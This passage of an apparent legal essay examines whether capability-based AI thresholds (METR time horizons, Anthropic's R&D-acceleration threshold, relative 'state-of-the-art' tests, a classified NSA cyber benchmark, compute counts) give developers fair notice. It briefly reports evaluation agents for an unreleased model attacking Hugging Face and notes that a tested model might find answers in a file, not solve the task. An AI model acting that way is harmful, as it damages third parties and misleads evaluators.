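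Suppose a statute imposed a duty on every model with a time horizon of at least 20 hours. METR's best estimate would put Opus 4.6 below the threshold, but its results would also be consistent with a horizon nearly five times the threshold, so Anthropic could not tell which side its model was on. A second laboratory using different tasks of the same kind might estimate 25 hours, even if neither laboratory had made a mistake.

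So far, the uncertainty concerns a fact that is hard to prove, and under *Williams* difficulty of proof does not make a law vague. More testing on long tasks would narrow the interval if the statute specified the kind of task and how to score it. The developer still faces an awkward decision before release unless the statute has a rule on margins of error.

The difficulty has grown as models have improved. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". A developer can use tests like these to show that its model exceeds a low threshold, but not that it falls short of a high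 one. Proof that a duty does not apply is therefore hardest to get for the developers with most reason to want it.

If the statute said only "a time horizon of at least 20 hours", more testing would not settle whether a model meets the threshold, because the answer also depends on choices the statute leaves open, such as how to grade the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

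The choice of tasks may matter even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, 20 hours on benchmark tasks would correspond to about 36 minutes of real work. The exact ratios deserve some caution because they rely on extrapolation, but even a tenfold difference would determine whether most models were covered.

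The statistical method also affects estimates of what a model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits results for 228 tasks and 26 models with more flexible curves and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

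A cautious legislature might prefer to use the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, but METR (2026) pointed out in January that improving on long tasks can reduce that length. Suppose a model has h = 10 hours and k = 1. Setting p at 0.8 in the formula gives an 80 percent horizon of 2.5 hours. The developer improves the model on very long tasks, which raises h to 12 hours but flattens the curve, lowering k to 0.7. The 80 percent horizon drops to about 1.7 hours. A statute with a two-hour threshold would cover the weaker model but not the stronger one.

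Elicitation adds another open choice, such as whether success with an expert's hints counts. Like the choice of tasks and grading, it leaves the fact itself undefined, as the wage law in *Connally* did. A developer has a stronger objection to that than to wide confidence intervals.

A developer may also have good reasons to doubt a clear result. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns, Anthropic found that a "helpful-only" variant of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as "inconclusive" because the variant seemed to have reached the top of what the test could measure and its targets were simulated people. The result might have settled whether a duty applied if a statute had named the test and the range, but if the statute referred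 to "a high capacity to manipulate people", Anthropic and a regulator could argue for years about whether the model met that description.

### Anthropic and its own threshold

Anthropic spent much of 2026 deciding whether it had crossed a threshold it had set itself. The threshold, part of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concerns the automation of research, with AI research as the main test case. The company plans stronger security and detailed records of its AI development around that threshold.

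Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

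The policy defines a doubled rate as two years' progress in one. If a normal year made training 9 times more effective, through more computing power and better methods, a doubled year would make it about 81 times more effective. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the work may not bring twice the progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, but even if he is right, the threshold might still not be met.

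The first route has caused little trouble so far, because a demanding threshold is fairly easy to apply while every model is far below it. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close" to substituting for its researchers. METR was uncertain about the later Claude Mythos 5.2 but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

The second route has been much harder. *Overview* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is Anthropic's published account of the model's testing and risks. It reports that earlier in the year Anthropic measured an acceleration of between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on the date it chose for the start of the faster trend. The company attributed the acceleration to human research and concluded that the threshold had not been met.

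In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR saw the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

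Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the issue to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces three versions of the prospectus. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by "what we expect from future models", not by what it had observed from current ones.

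The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, gave Anthropic's view that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected pace. But a regulator with a rule about "models that double the pace of progress" would have found them confusing, because the company had met the threshold without identifying a model that did.

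METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of 2, so it is uncertain whether the rate had reached it. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

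The confidence interval reflects a fact that is hard to prove, and results from more models could narrow it. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 arises instead because the threshold does not name an index or fix the date when the faster trend began, so analysts with identical data can calculate different quantities and each call theirs the rate of progress. Even if they agreed on the number, they could still dispute words such as "plausible" and "substantially". METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which most people would call substantial, but it was very unsure of the figure.

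Disagreement remained even with better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The day before Anthropic announced its determination, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had read the assessment alongside the policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold.

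The words "or expect" made the decision somewhat easier for Anthropic, because a company can know what it expects even if it cannot measure its pace of progress, much as the defendant in *Williams* knew his own belief. An outsider would find the decision harder, because Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models confidential. In a statute, the same words would also favour a developer that avoided making forecasts.

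Critics of capability triggers can cite this episode in their favour. Anthropic wrote the rule, had nearly all the relevant data and could ask the drafters what they meant. If it still needed months to decide, a smaller company interpreting a statute would probably do worse. Anthropic's admission that it had recognised past acceleration only afterwards particularly helps the critics' case, because a legal duty that began when the threshold was crossed would have applied before the company knew.

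But this threshold is unusually hard to judge. It concerns the pace of a whole company's research and the reasons for that pace, whereas most proposed laws concern what one model can do. Anthropic also had less reason to make the threshold precise, because it faced no fine for misreading it. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether it has crossed its thresholds.

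Anthropic knew by August that it was close to the line. Under *Cantoni*, a professional that knows it is in a grey area has to take care and accept the risk of being wrong, and Justice Holmes said much the same in *Nash*. A developer that cannot tell which side of the line it is on may therefore still have had warning. The objection is stronger when the developer had no reason to think it was near the line.

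### When other people improve the model

A developer can test its model carefully, conclude correctly that no duty applies, and become covered later because of something a stranger did. Suppose the company in the example releases its model, and six months later a programmer publishes free software that lets the model plan an attack, check its progress and try again. Although the company has changed nothing, the model now breaks into 60 percent of the practice networks unaided, up from a third.

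The April 2024 text of SB 1047 accounted for this by defining "posttraining modification" to include giving a model access to tools or data and combining it with other software. Falling prices can have a similar effect. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies get far more out of their models than customers do because they run them with much more computing power. As prices fall, criminals may be able to afford an attack next year that only a laboratory can afford this year.

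The legal problem depends on what the statute means by "can". If it means whatever an expert could ever get the model to do, the model had the capability on the day of release, and the new software only revealed it. The company was then wrong from the start about a fact it may have had no way of discovering. If "can" means what the model achieves with the tools that exist at the time, the company was right at first, and its status changed on the day the programmer published the software. A statute that does not choose between these meanings leaves both the scope of the duty and its start date undefined.

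The closest US precedent on a duty that arises without any new act is *Lambert v. California* (1957). A Los Angeles ordinance required people with felony convictions to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Virginia Lambert had a forgery conviction and had lived there for over seven years. After the police arrested her on suspicion of another offence, prosecutors charged her with failing to register. A court fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

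The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Douglas accepted that ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, but he called Lambert's conduct "wholly passive" and reasoned that living in a city would not prompt anyone to ask about a register. The state could punish her only if she knew, or probably knew, of the duty and still failed to comply. The Court was also troubled that she had no chance to register once she learned of the ordinance.

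A developer fined for failing to notify a regulator about its improved model could similarly complain that it did nothing new and was being punished for not filing a form. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Lambert knew about her conviction but not the law, while an AI developer almost certainly knows the law and is instead unaware of what its model can do. Courts usually deal with that kind of factual ignorance through scienter requirements.

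The developer is also in a business where people expect regulation. In *United States v. International Minerals* (1971), a company shipped sulphuric acid without describing it properly in the shipping papers. The Supreme Court held that anyone who deals in dangerous materials can be presumed to know that regulations exist. A company selling a model that breaks into computer networks would struggle to claim that, like an ordinary resident, it had no reason to ask whether any rules applied.

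A company is also not passive if it runs the model on its own computers and sells access every day. It can watch how customers use the model, repeat its tests when important new software appears, and suspend the service. A legislature can strengthen this argument by requiring regular checks. The April 2024 text of SB 1047 required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards periodically "in light of the growing capabilities of covered models". A developer that skipped those checks would have broken a duty it knew about, so *Lambert* would be of little help to it.

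Later courts have rarely extended *Lambert*. In *Texaco v. Short* (1982), the Supreme Court considered an Indiana law under which owners lost mineral rights they had not used for 20 years, unless they filed a claim. Some owners said nobody had told them. The Court upheld the law, which had given existing owners two years to file, and reasoned that people generally have to learn what published laws require. It remarked that later cases lent some support to Justice Frankfurter's prediction, in his *Lambert* dissent, that the decision would prove "an isolated deviation from the strong current of precedents".

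A regulator could therefore probably fine a developer that changed nothing within a reasonable time after someone publicly demonstrated its model's new ability. A fine for the period before anybody had demonstrated it would be much harder to justify, particularly if the statute required no further testing. In the EU, the developer would have a more direct defence to such a fine, because the Commission has to show intention or negligence.

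Once a developer has published a model's weights and others have copied them, it cannot recall the copies or control what software people attach to them. If the model later crosses a capability threshold, the developer can still notify a regulator or publish a warning, but it cannot prevent theft of the weights or shut down every copy, even if the law defines those duties clearly and the developer has ample notice.

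## When the line depends on rival models or is kept secret

A developer could know everything about its own model and still be unsure whether a law covers it. This can happen when the law compares the model with rivals' models, as the EU AI Act does, or when officials keep the threshold secret, as the US government has done since June 2026.

### Covered in January, doubtful in June

Suppose a regulator measures capability on a single index from 0 to 100, so that nobody has to compare skill in coding with skill in biology. In January, the three best models on sale score 58, 60 and 63. A company then releases a model that scores 64, which beats all three, so the European definition clearly covers it. By June, three rivals have released models that score 74, 77 and 81. The company's model still scores 64 and can break into the same networks as before, but it no longer matches the leaders.

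The definition does not give a date for the comparison. If the comparison happens once, when the model goes on sale, the company keeps its duties for as long as it sells the model. If the comparison is continuous, the duties ended at some point in the spring, when rivals overtook the model. A company that stops safety testing in June because it thinks the comparison is continuous risks a fine if a court later decides that it happens only once. The company cannot settle the question by asking for a reassessment, because only providers whose models the Commission has designated can request one.

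A single comparison is easier to apply, but it treats similar companies differently. A company that releases a model scoring 64 in July has no duties, while the company that released a model with the same score in January still has them. A developer with a finished model in May would also have a reason to wait a few weeks for a rival's release. A continuous comparison avoids both problems but removes the duties from a model that is as dangerous as before. That might be acceptable for hacking, since attackers would switch to the stronger models and software makers would have had five months to fix the flaws that the older one could find. It makes less sense for biological weapons, because a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen does not become safer when a better one appears.

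The line can also fall when leading models are withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from all users. If a law compared models only with those on sale, and these two were the leaders, a weaker model could have become one of the "most advanced" overnight and would have lost that status when the two returned.

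If a law also counted unreleased models, outsiders could not make the comparison at all. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that OpenAI researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model. No rival could have tested that model. A limited release causes a similar problem. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Anthropic gave a preview version of Claude Mythos to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence. A developer outside that group had to rely on what Anthropic published.

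The EU definition partly avoids this, because models still in development do not count as general-purpose models. But testing a rival's model can understate its capability even when anyone can buy it, because the product may refuse requests to attack a network while its maker can test a version that does not refuse. A developer whose own model succeeds 50 percent of the time might therefore measure the leading model at 40 percent and wrongly conclude that it has overtaken the leader, whose maker knows the model can reach 70 percent.

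### Drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones

American drug law has used a comparative line since 1986. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act applies to drugs meant for human consumption whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two strictest federal lists. The drug must also have a similar or stronger effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. Congress wanted to stop chemists from slightly altering a banned molecule and selling the result legally. A capability definition similarly covers a leading model built with too little computing power to reach a compute threshold.

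In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a seller must know to be guilty. Stephen McFadden had supplied stimulants known as bath salts to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, in packets marked "not for human consumption". He said he had not known that the drugs counted as analogues. The Court held that the government had to prove knowledge in one of two ways. It could show that McFadden knew the law controlled the drugs, even if he didn't know what they were, or that he knew which drugs they were and what features made them analogues, even if he had never heard of the Act. McFadden also argued that the government's reading would make the Act too vague. Justice Thomas replied that a knowledge requirement eases that concern.

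A similar requirement would protect an AI developer that did not know how good its rivals' models were, because it would not know one of the facts that bring its own model within the law, but it would not protect a developer that knew every score and wrongly decided that 60 does not "match" 63. Knowledge requirements therefore help more with relative thresholds than with words such as "high". However, a developer could protect itself by not looking at its rivals' results. A legislature could prevent this by also penalising recklessness.

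The Analogue Act is in one respect easier to apply than the EU definition, because a chemist can look up the listed drugs, and the list does not change whenever a competitor starts selling a stronger drug. But the Act's phrase "substantially similar" has caused difficulty. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado held the Act vague as applied to a drug called AET, because chemists had no agreed method for judging whether two structures were similar. Most other courts have rejected vagueness challenges to the Act. The government can end doubt about a particular drug by listing it, as it did in October 2011 with MDPV, one of the stimulants McFadden had sold.

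A published reference list would give AI developers a similar starting point. It could name the models to compare against, their scores, the set-up that produced the scores, and the date from which each entry applied. The company in the example would look up the scores 58, 60 and 63 in January and check in June whether the regulator had replaced them. It would no longer have to guess whether unreleased or withdrawn models count. The European Commission must publish a list of the models that the systemic-risk rules cover, but that list does not identify which of them is the standard for others. Even a good reference list would leave open how close a score has to be to "match", and what to do about a model that leads in one field and trails in another.

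The Clean Air Act shows how a regulator can remove even those doubts. For many toxic pollutants, the Environmental Protection Agency must set limits for existing plants that are at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12 percent of similar plants. Each factory's obligations therefore depend on its competitors. But the agency calculates and publishes the limit, so factory managers don't have to estimate their rivals' emissions. It can also allow plants up to three years to comply. An AI regulator could publish a score in the same way, though it would have to work much faster, since every model on the market might reach that score within three years.

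### The classified benchmark

The June 2026 executive order also sets a threshold, but developers cannot look it up. The White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The process measures only cyber capabilities, so it presumably would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology.

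The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The phrase could refer to the general threshold, to the status of a particular model, or to both. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see them. Under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

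A developer can still ask officials whether a model under development qualifies, and their answer could settle the matter for that model without revealing the test. The order also rules out mandatory licensing.

Critics pointed out that only part of the scheme is voluntary. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He objected that developers could neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider security clearances for staff who will handle classified evaluations. The largest companies can probably manage that, but a start-up with 30 employees may have no cleared staff.

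The government has a reasonable argument for keeping the test questions secret. A published hacking test would show foreign governments which attacks American officials consider most dangerous, and developers could train a model to fall just short of the threshold. The argument for hiding the passing score is weaker. A developer that knew the passing score and could submit its model for testing would know whether the model crossed the threshold without seeing the questions.

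### What followed in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not say what the framework contained. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

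Officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then described the framework's contents, citing several people briefed on the meetings. They said that a covered frontier model is closed-source (its developer does not publish the weights), has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

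If that account is right, it weakens the best legal defence of the June order, which is that a secret threshold can still be an exact score. A company in the room would know the wording but still be unsure whether its model qualified. "State-of-the-art" is also a relative term, so the company's status could change with a rival's next release. The classified benchmark may give both terms precise values, but only people who have seen it would know those values.

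Companies that weren't involved knew even less. Nolan reports that some developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download, were unsure whether they could submit them and worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates what the order requires, since a developer can release a model without asking anyone, but customer pressure could make the "government-approved" label matter commercially.

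In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part in the scheme. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Another source of information may be shrinking. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. A developer could use such independent comparisons to work out whether its model is "state-of-the-art".

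### If the secret line carried a penalty

The order sets no fine and blocks no release, so it takes no liberty or property from a developer that ignores the June framework. Such a developer therefore has little basis for a due process claim. Even a very unclear definition raises little difficulty if nobody has to act on it. To sue, a company would also have to show that the classification had caused it concrete harm.

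Congress could change this by making the 30-day government review mandatory and fining developers that skip it. If the threshold stayed classified, a company could then break the law with no way to find out that the law applied to it, even with careful testing and good lawyers.

In 2005, security staff in Vienna made Gottfried Heinrich leave a plane because he had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. The list of banned objects was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation. In *Heinrich* (C-345/06), the EU's Court of Justice held that the annex could not bind passengers, because people must be able to find out exactly what obligations a rule imposes on them. The Commission would face the same objection if it fined a provider for exceeding a secret benchmark score. It could avoid the problem by sending the provider an individual decision, which takes effect on receipt.

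The closest American rule is in the Freedom of Information Act. If an agency should have published a rule in the Federal Register and did not, it may not use that rule against anyone who lacked "actual and timely notice" of it. However, the Act exempts properly classified material, so the government could argue that this protection does not apply to the NSA's threshold. A developer would then have to rely on the Constitution.

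The government would probably cite *Kashem*, in which four US citizens challenged their placement on the No Fly List. The list names people whom the government considers a threat of certain kinds of terrorism. The government had told the four men that they were on the list and given them at least some of its reasons, but it withheld part of its evidence and gave them no live hearing. The Ninth Circuit rejected their vagueness claim and found the procedure adequate.

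In *Kashem*, the government kept evidence secret, but the men could read the criteria. A classified AI threshold hides the criterion itself. The case would be much more useful to a government that published a passing score and withheld only the test questions than to one that kept the score secret too. If the score were secret, a developer could dispute every fact about its model without knowing which ones mattered.

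Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by requiring every developer of a large model to ask the NSA whether the model crosses the secret threshold, and by imposing no duty until the NSA has answered. Developers would then not be fined for misjudging a number they couldn't see. The legal dispute would shift to how the agency reached its answer.

### What hearing a firm is owed

American law distinguishes between setting a general rule and applying it to one party. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Denver property owners had no constitutional right to individual hearings when Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in the city by 40 percent. On that reasoning, a developer has no constitutional right to be heard about where an AI threshold should be. It has a much stronger claim to be heard about whether its own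 model exceeds the threshold, if that finding takes away something the Constitution protects.

Judges use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what kind of hearing is necessary. George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded from medical reports that he could work again. They had invited him to respond in writing, and he could have a full hearing after the payments stopped, but he wanted one beforehand. The Supreme Court weighed three things: how much the decision affected him, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake that a better one would prevent, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government. It ruled against him, partly because the medical reports were fairly reliable and an oral hearing would have added little.

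An AI developer could make a stronger argument than Eldridge about the risk of mistakes. Besides the uncertainty about elicitation, a faulty test might let a model find the answers in a file instead of breaking into the network. The developer's engineers are well placed to spot such a fault, but only if they can see how the test worked. The government, however, would want to keep the questions secret and decide before the model went on sale. A court would probably require officials to disclose the score, the threshold and their main reasons, and to consider a written reply. It would be less likely to require a live hearing or disclosure of the questions.

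A label can amount to a deprivation even without a fine, but damage to reputation alone is not enough under the Supreme Court's decision in *Paul v. Davis* (1976). In August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed a ruling for the government in a case brought by Hesai, a technology company on the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies." The court held, in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), that Hesai was entitled to due process because the label had both damaged its name and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Unless there was a particular need for urgency, officials had to first warn the company, show it the unclassified material and let it respond in writing. If being a "covered frontier model" ever affected a developer's eligibility for contracts, the developer could cite this decision.

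A month later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon had excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contract terms against using it for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The court rejected the company's due process claim because the department had promptly notified it of the exclusion and the reasons, and then given it a fair chance to object. The statute lets officials delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires it. In August, a federal trial judge in California had ruled for Anthropic on a separate designation under a different statute, finding no urgency that justified acting without warning. Neither dispute concerned a capability threshold, but they suggest that a developer's right to object *before* a designation will depend heavily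 on whether the government can show that it could not wait.

EU law offers more protection on this point. The Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual decision against them, to see their file (subject to legitimate confidentiality), and to receive reasons. The AI Act also applies a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond.

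These rights still apply when the evidence is secret. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a terrorism suspect whose assets the EU had frozen was entitled to know the reasons. If security prevented disclosure of the evidence to him, judges could examine it and decide how far to rely on it. If the authorities would not show it even to the judges, the court had to decide without it. If a provider were told only that its model had exceeded a confidential benchmark, the designation would probably fail that test.

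### Whether an individual notice cures an unclear rule

Once a company receives a designation, it can no longer say it does not know whether the law covers its model. If its duties begin only after that date, it has fair notice of them even if the general definition is hopelessly vague. Defenders of vague capability definitions can therefore argue that designation solves the problem.

Chicago made a similar argument in *Morales*. Its ordinance punished people only if they disobeyed a police order to move on, and the city said that the order gave them enough notice. Justice Stevens, joined by two other Justices, disagreed. An officer gave the order only after deciding that somebody was already loitering, so it came too late to tell that person how to avoid being ordered to move. A majority of the Court agreed that the ordinance also gave officers too much discretion.

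The comparison with Chicago only partly fits an AI regulator. A designation that requires a company to write a safety report by next spring leaves it time to comply or go to court. But if the designation stops a release, the company may already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it learns that the rule applies. An individual notice also does not prevent selective enforcement, the main concern in *Kolender*. An official applying a definition as loose as "state-of-the-art" could still designate some models and not others like them, however clear each notice was.

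In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters are fairly common for chip exports to China, but that nobody had used one so broadly. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass its models' safeguards, and that other companies' models had the same weaknesses. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is doubtful that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. S&P Global (2026) reports that an official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the controls and that the law did not require such a review.

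Anthropic knew exactly what the letter required and complied at once. Other developers learned of the order from Anthropic's announcement and could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Even then, they could not tell which capabilities would lead to such an order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the department withdrew the controls after reviewing the models with Anthropic. If officials published their reasons each time they imposed or lifted controls on a model, other companies could gradually work out where the line was, as lawyers do from court judgments. Confidential letters would leave the rule just as unclear, no matter how many decisions officials made.

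## Whether a numerical proxy is clearer

Many critics of capability definitions would replace them with a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. A model's count stays the same when a rival releases a better model, and a legislature can publish the threshold without helping anyone evade a test.

A developer can estimate the count before training begins. For an ordinary language model, the number of operations is roughly

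C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. Engineers choose both numbers in advance. If they plan to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, they know that it will take about 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

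An inspector can check the total afterwards from different records. If 21,000 chips ran for 100 days, and each could do 10^15 operations a second but was busy 40 percent of the time, they did about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. A developer that wanted to hide a large run would have to falsify its data centre's records as well as its engineers'. The count also allows comparisons between companies, because an operation is the same at every company.

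The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept an estimate from either method if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was much less precise, with the top of the confidence interval 16 times the bottom. But even a 30 percent margin can matter near the European threshold. The company that recorded 8 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

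### Which operations count

Under *Williams*, a statute is clear if it specifies precisely which fact matters. A threshold based on a number of operations meets that test only if the statute also specifies which operations to count.

SB 53 adds up the computation used in all stages of training, so a developer cannot stay below the 10^26 threshold by splitting one run into several. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications. The statute also names reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. A model can therefore cross the threshold through updates. A version released in March might total 9 × 10^25 and the September version 1.05 × 10^26, even though customers can barely tell them apart.

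California's statute does not mention synthetic data, which is text that one AI model generates for training another. The EU guidelines count the operations used to generate such text, unless the text is publicly available. Whether California's law applies could depend on whether those operations count. In the example below, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used an older trillion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion of the 30 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

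| Work | Synthetic data left out | Synthetic data counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and largest stage | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 × 10^25 | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Writing synthetic data | 0 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Total | 8.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

The developer would argue that the older model wrote the synthetic data before training began, and that SB 53 covers operations used to train. It could add that the EU's AI Act expressly mentions synthetic data, an example California's legislators did not follow. The state could reply that SB 53 lists stages the count must "include", so other stages may count too. It could also point out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which are also training material and plainly count under the statute. Neither side's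 argument is decisive, and the question resembles the one about "training" and "development" data that Judge Bernal left open in xAI's case. But the problem is ambiguity, not vagueness, so the legislature could settle it by adding one sentence.

Training operations are easier to count for distilled models, but the result is harder to justify. On the natural reading of both texts, the operations used to train the large "teacher" model do not count toward the small "student" model's total, however much of the teacher's ability the student inherits. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act at first tried to close this gap by covering distilled models as well, but amendments in March 2026 removed that clause and adopted California's wording.

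Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging their parameters. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26 if both training runs count, but SB 53 does not specify whether they do. The EU guidelines count any compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which suggests adding the two runs together. But if the two models were variants of a single model that took 5 × 10^25 operations, adding their totals would count those operations twice, and the right figure would be 7 × 10^25.

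### Changing somebody else's model

Many start-ups download a model that another company has published and train it further on, say, medical records or legal documents. The EU guidelines treat such a firm as the provider of a new model only if this further training used more than a third of the operations used to train the original.

For an original that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 itself. If the firm doesn't know the original figure, which developers often keep private, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. The firm can then calculate the threshold with information it has. But a firm could remove a model's safeguards, or train it specifically to break into networks, with far less than a third of the original computation.

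California's rule is less clear in one respect. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the second company has used 22 percent of the original amount and would not become the provider in Europe. In California, the cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person itself used or intends to use, and neither company used 10^26 operations. California might therefore have a frontier model for which nobody owes any duties. A court could avoid this by attributing the original run to the second company, but a start-up that had used a small fraction of the total computing power could reasonably be surprised.

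### Frontier models below the line

These counting problems affect companies near the threshold. A more serious problem is that the threshold may be in the wrong place. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, says the total includes reinforcement learning, so the models would be below California's threshold unless their synthetic data put them over it.

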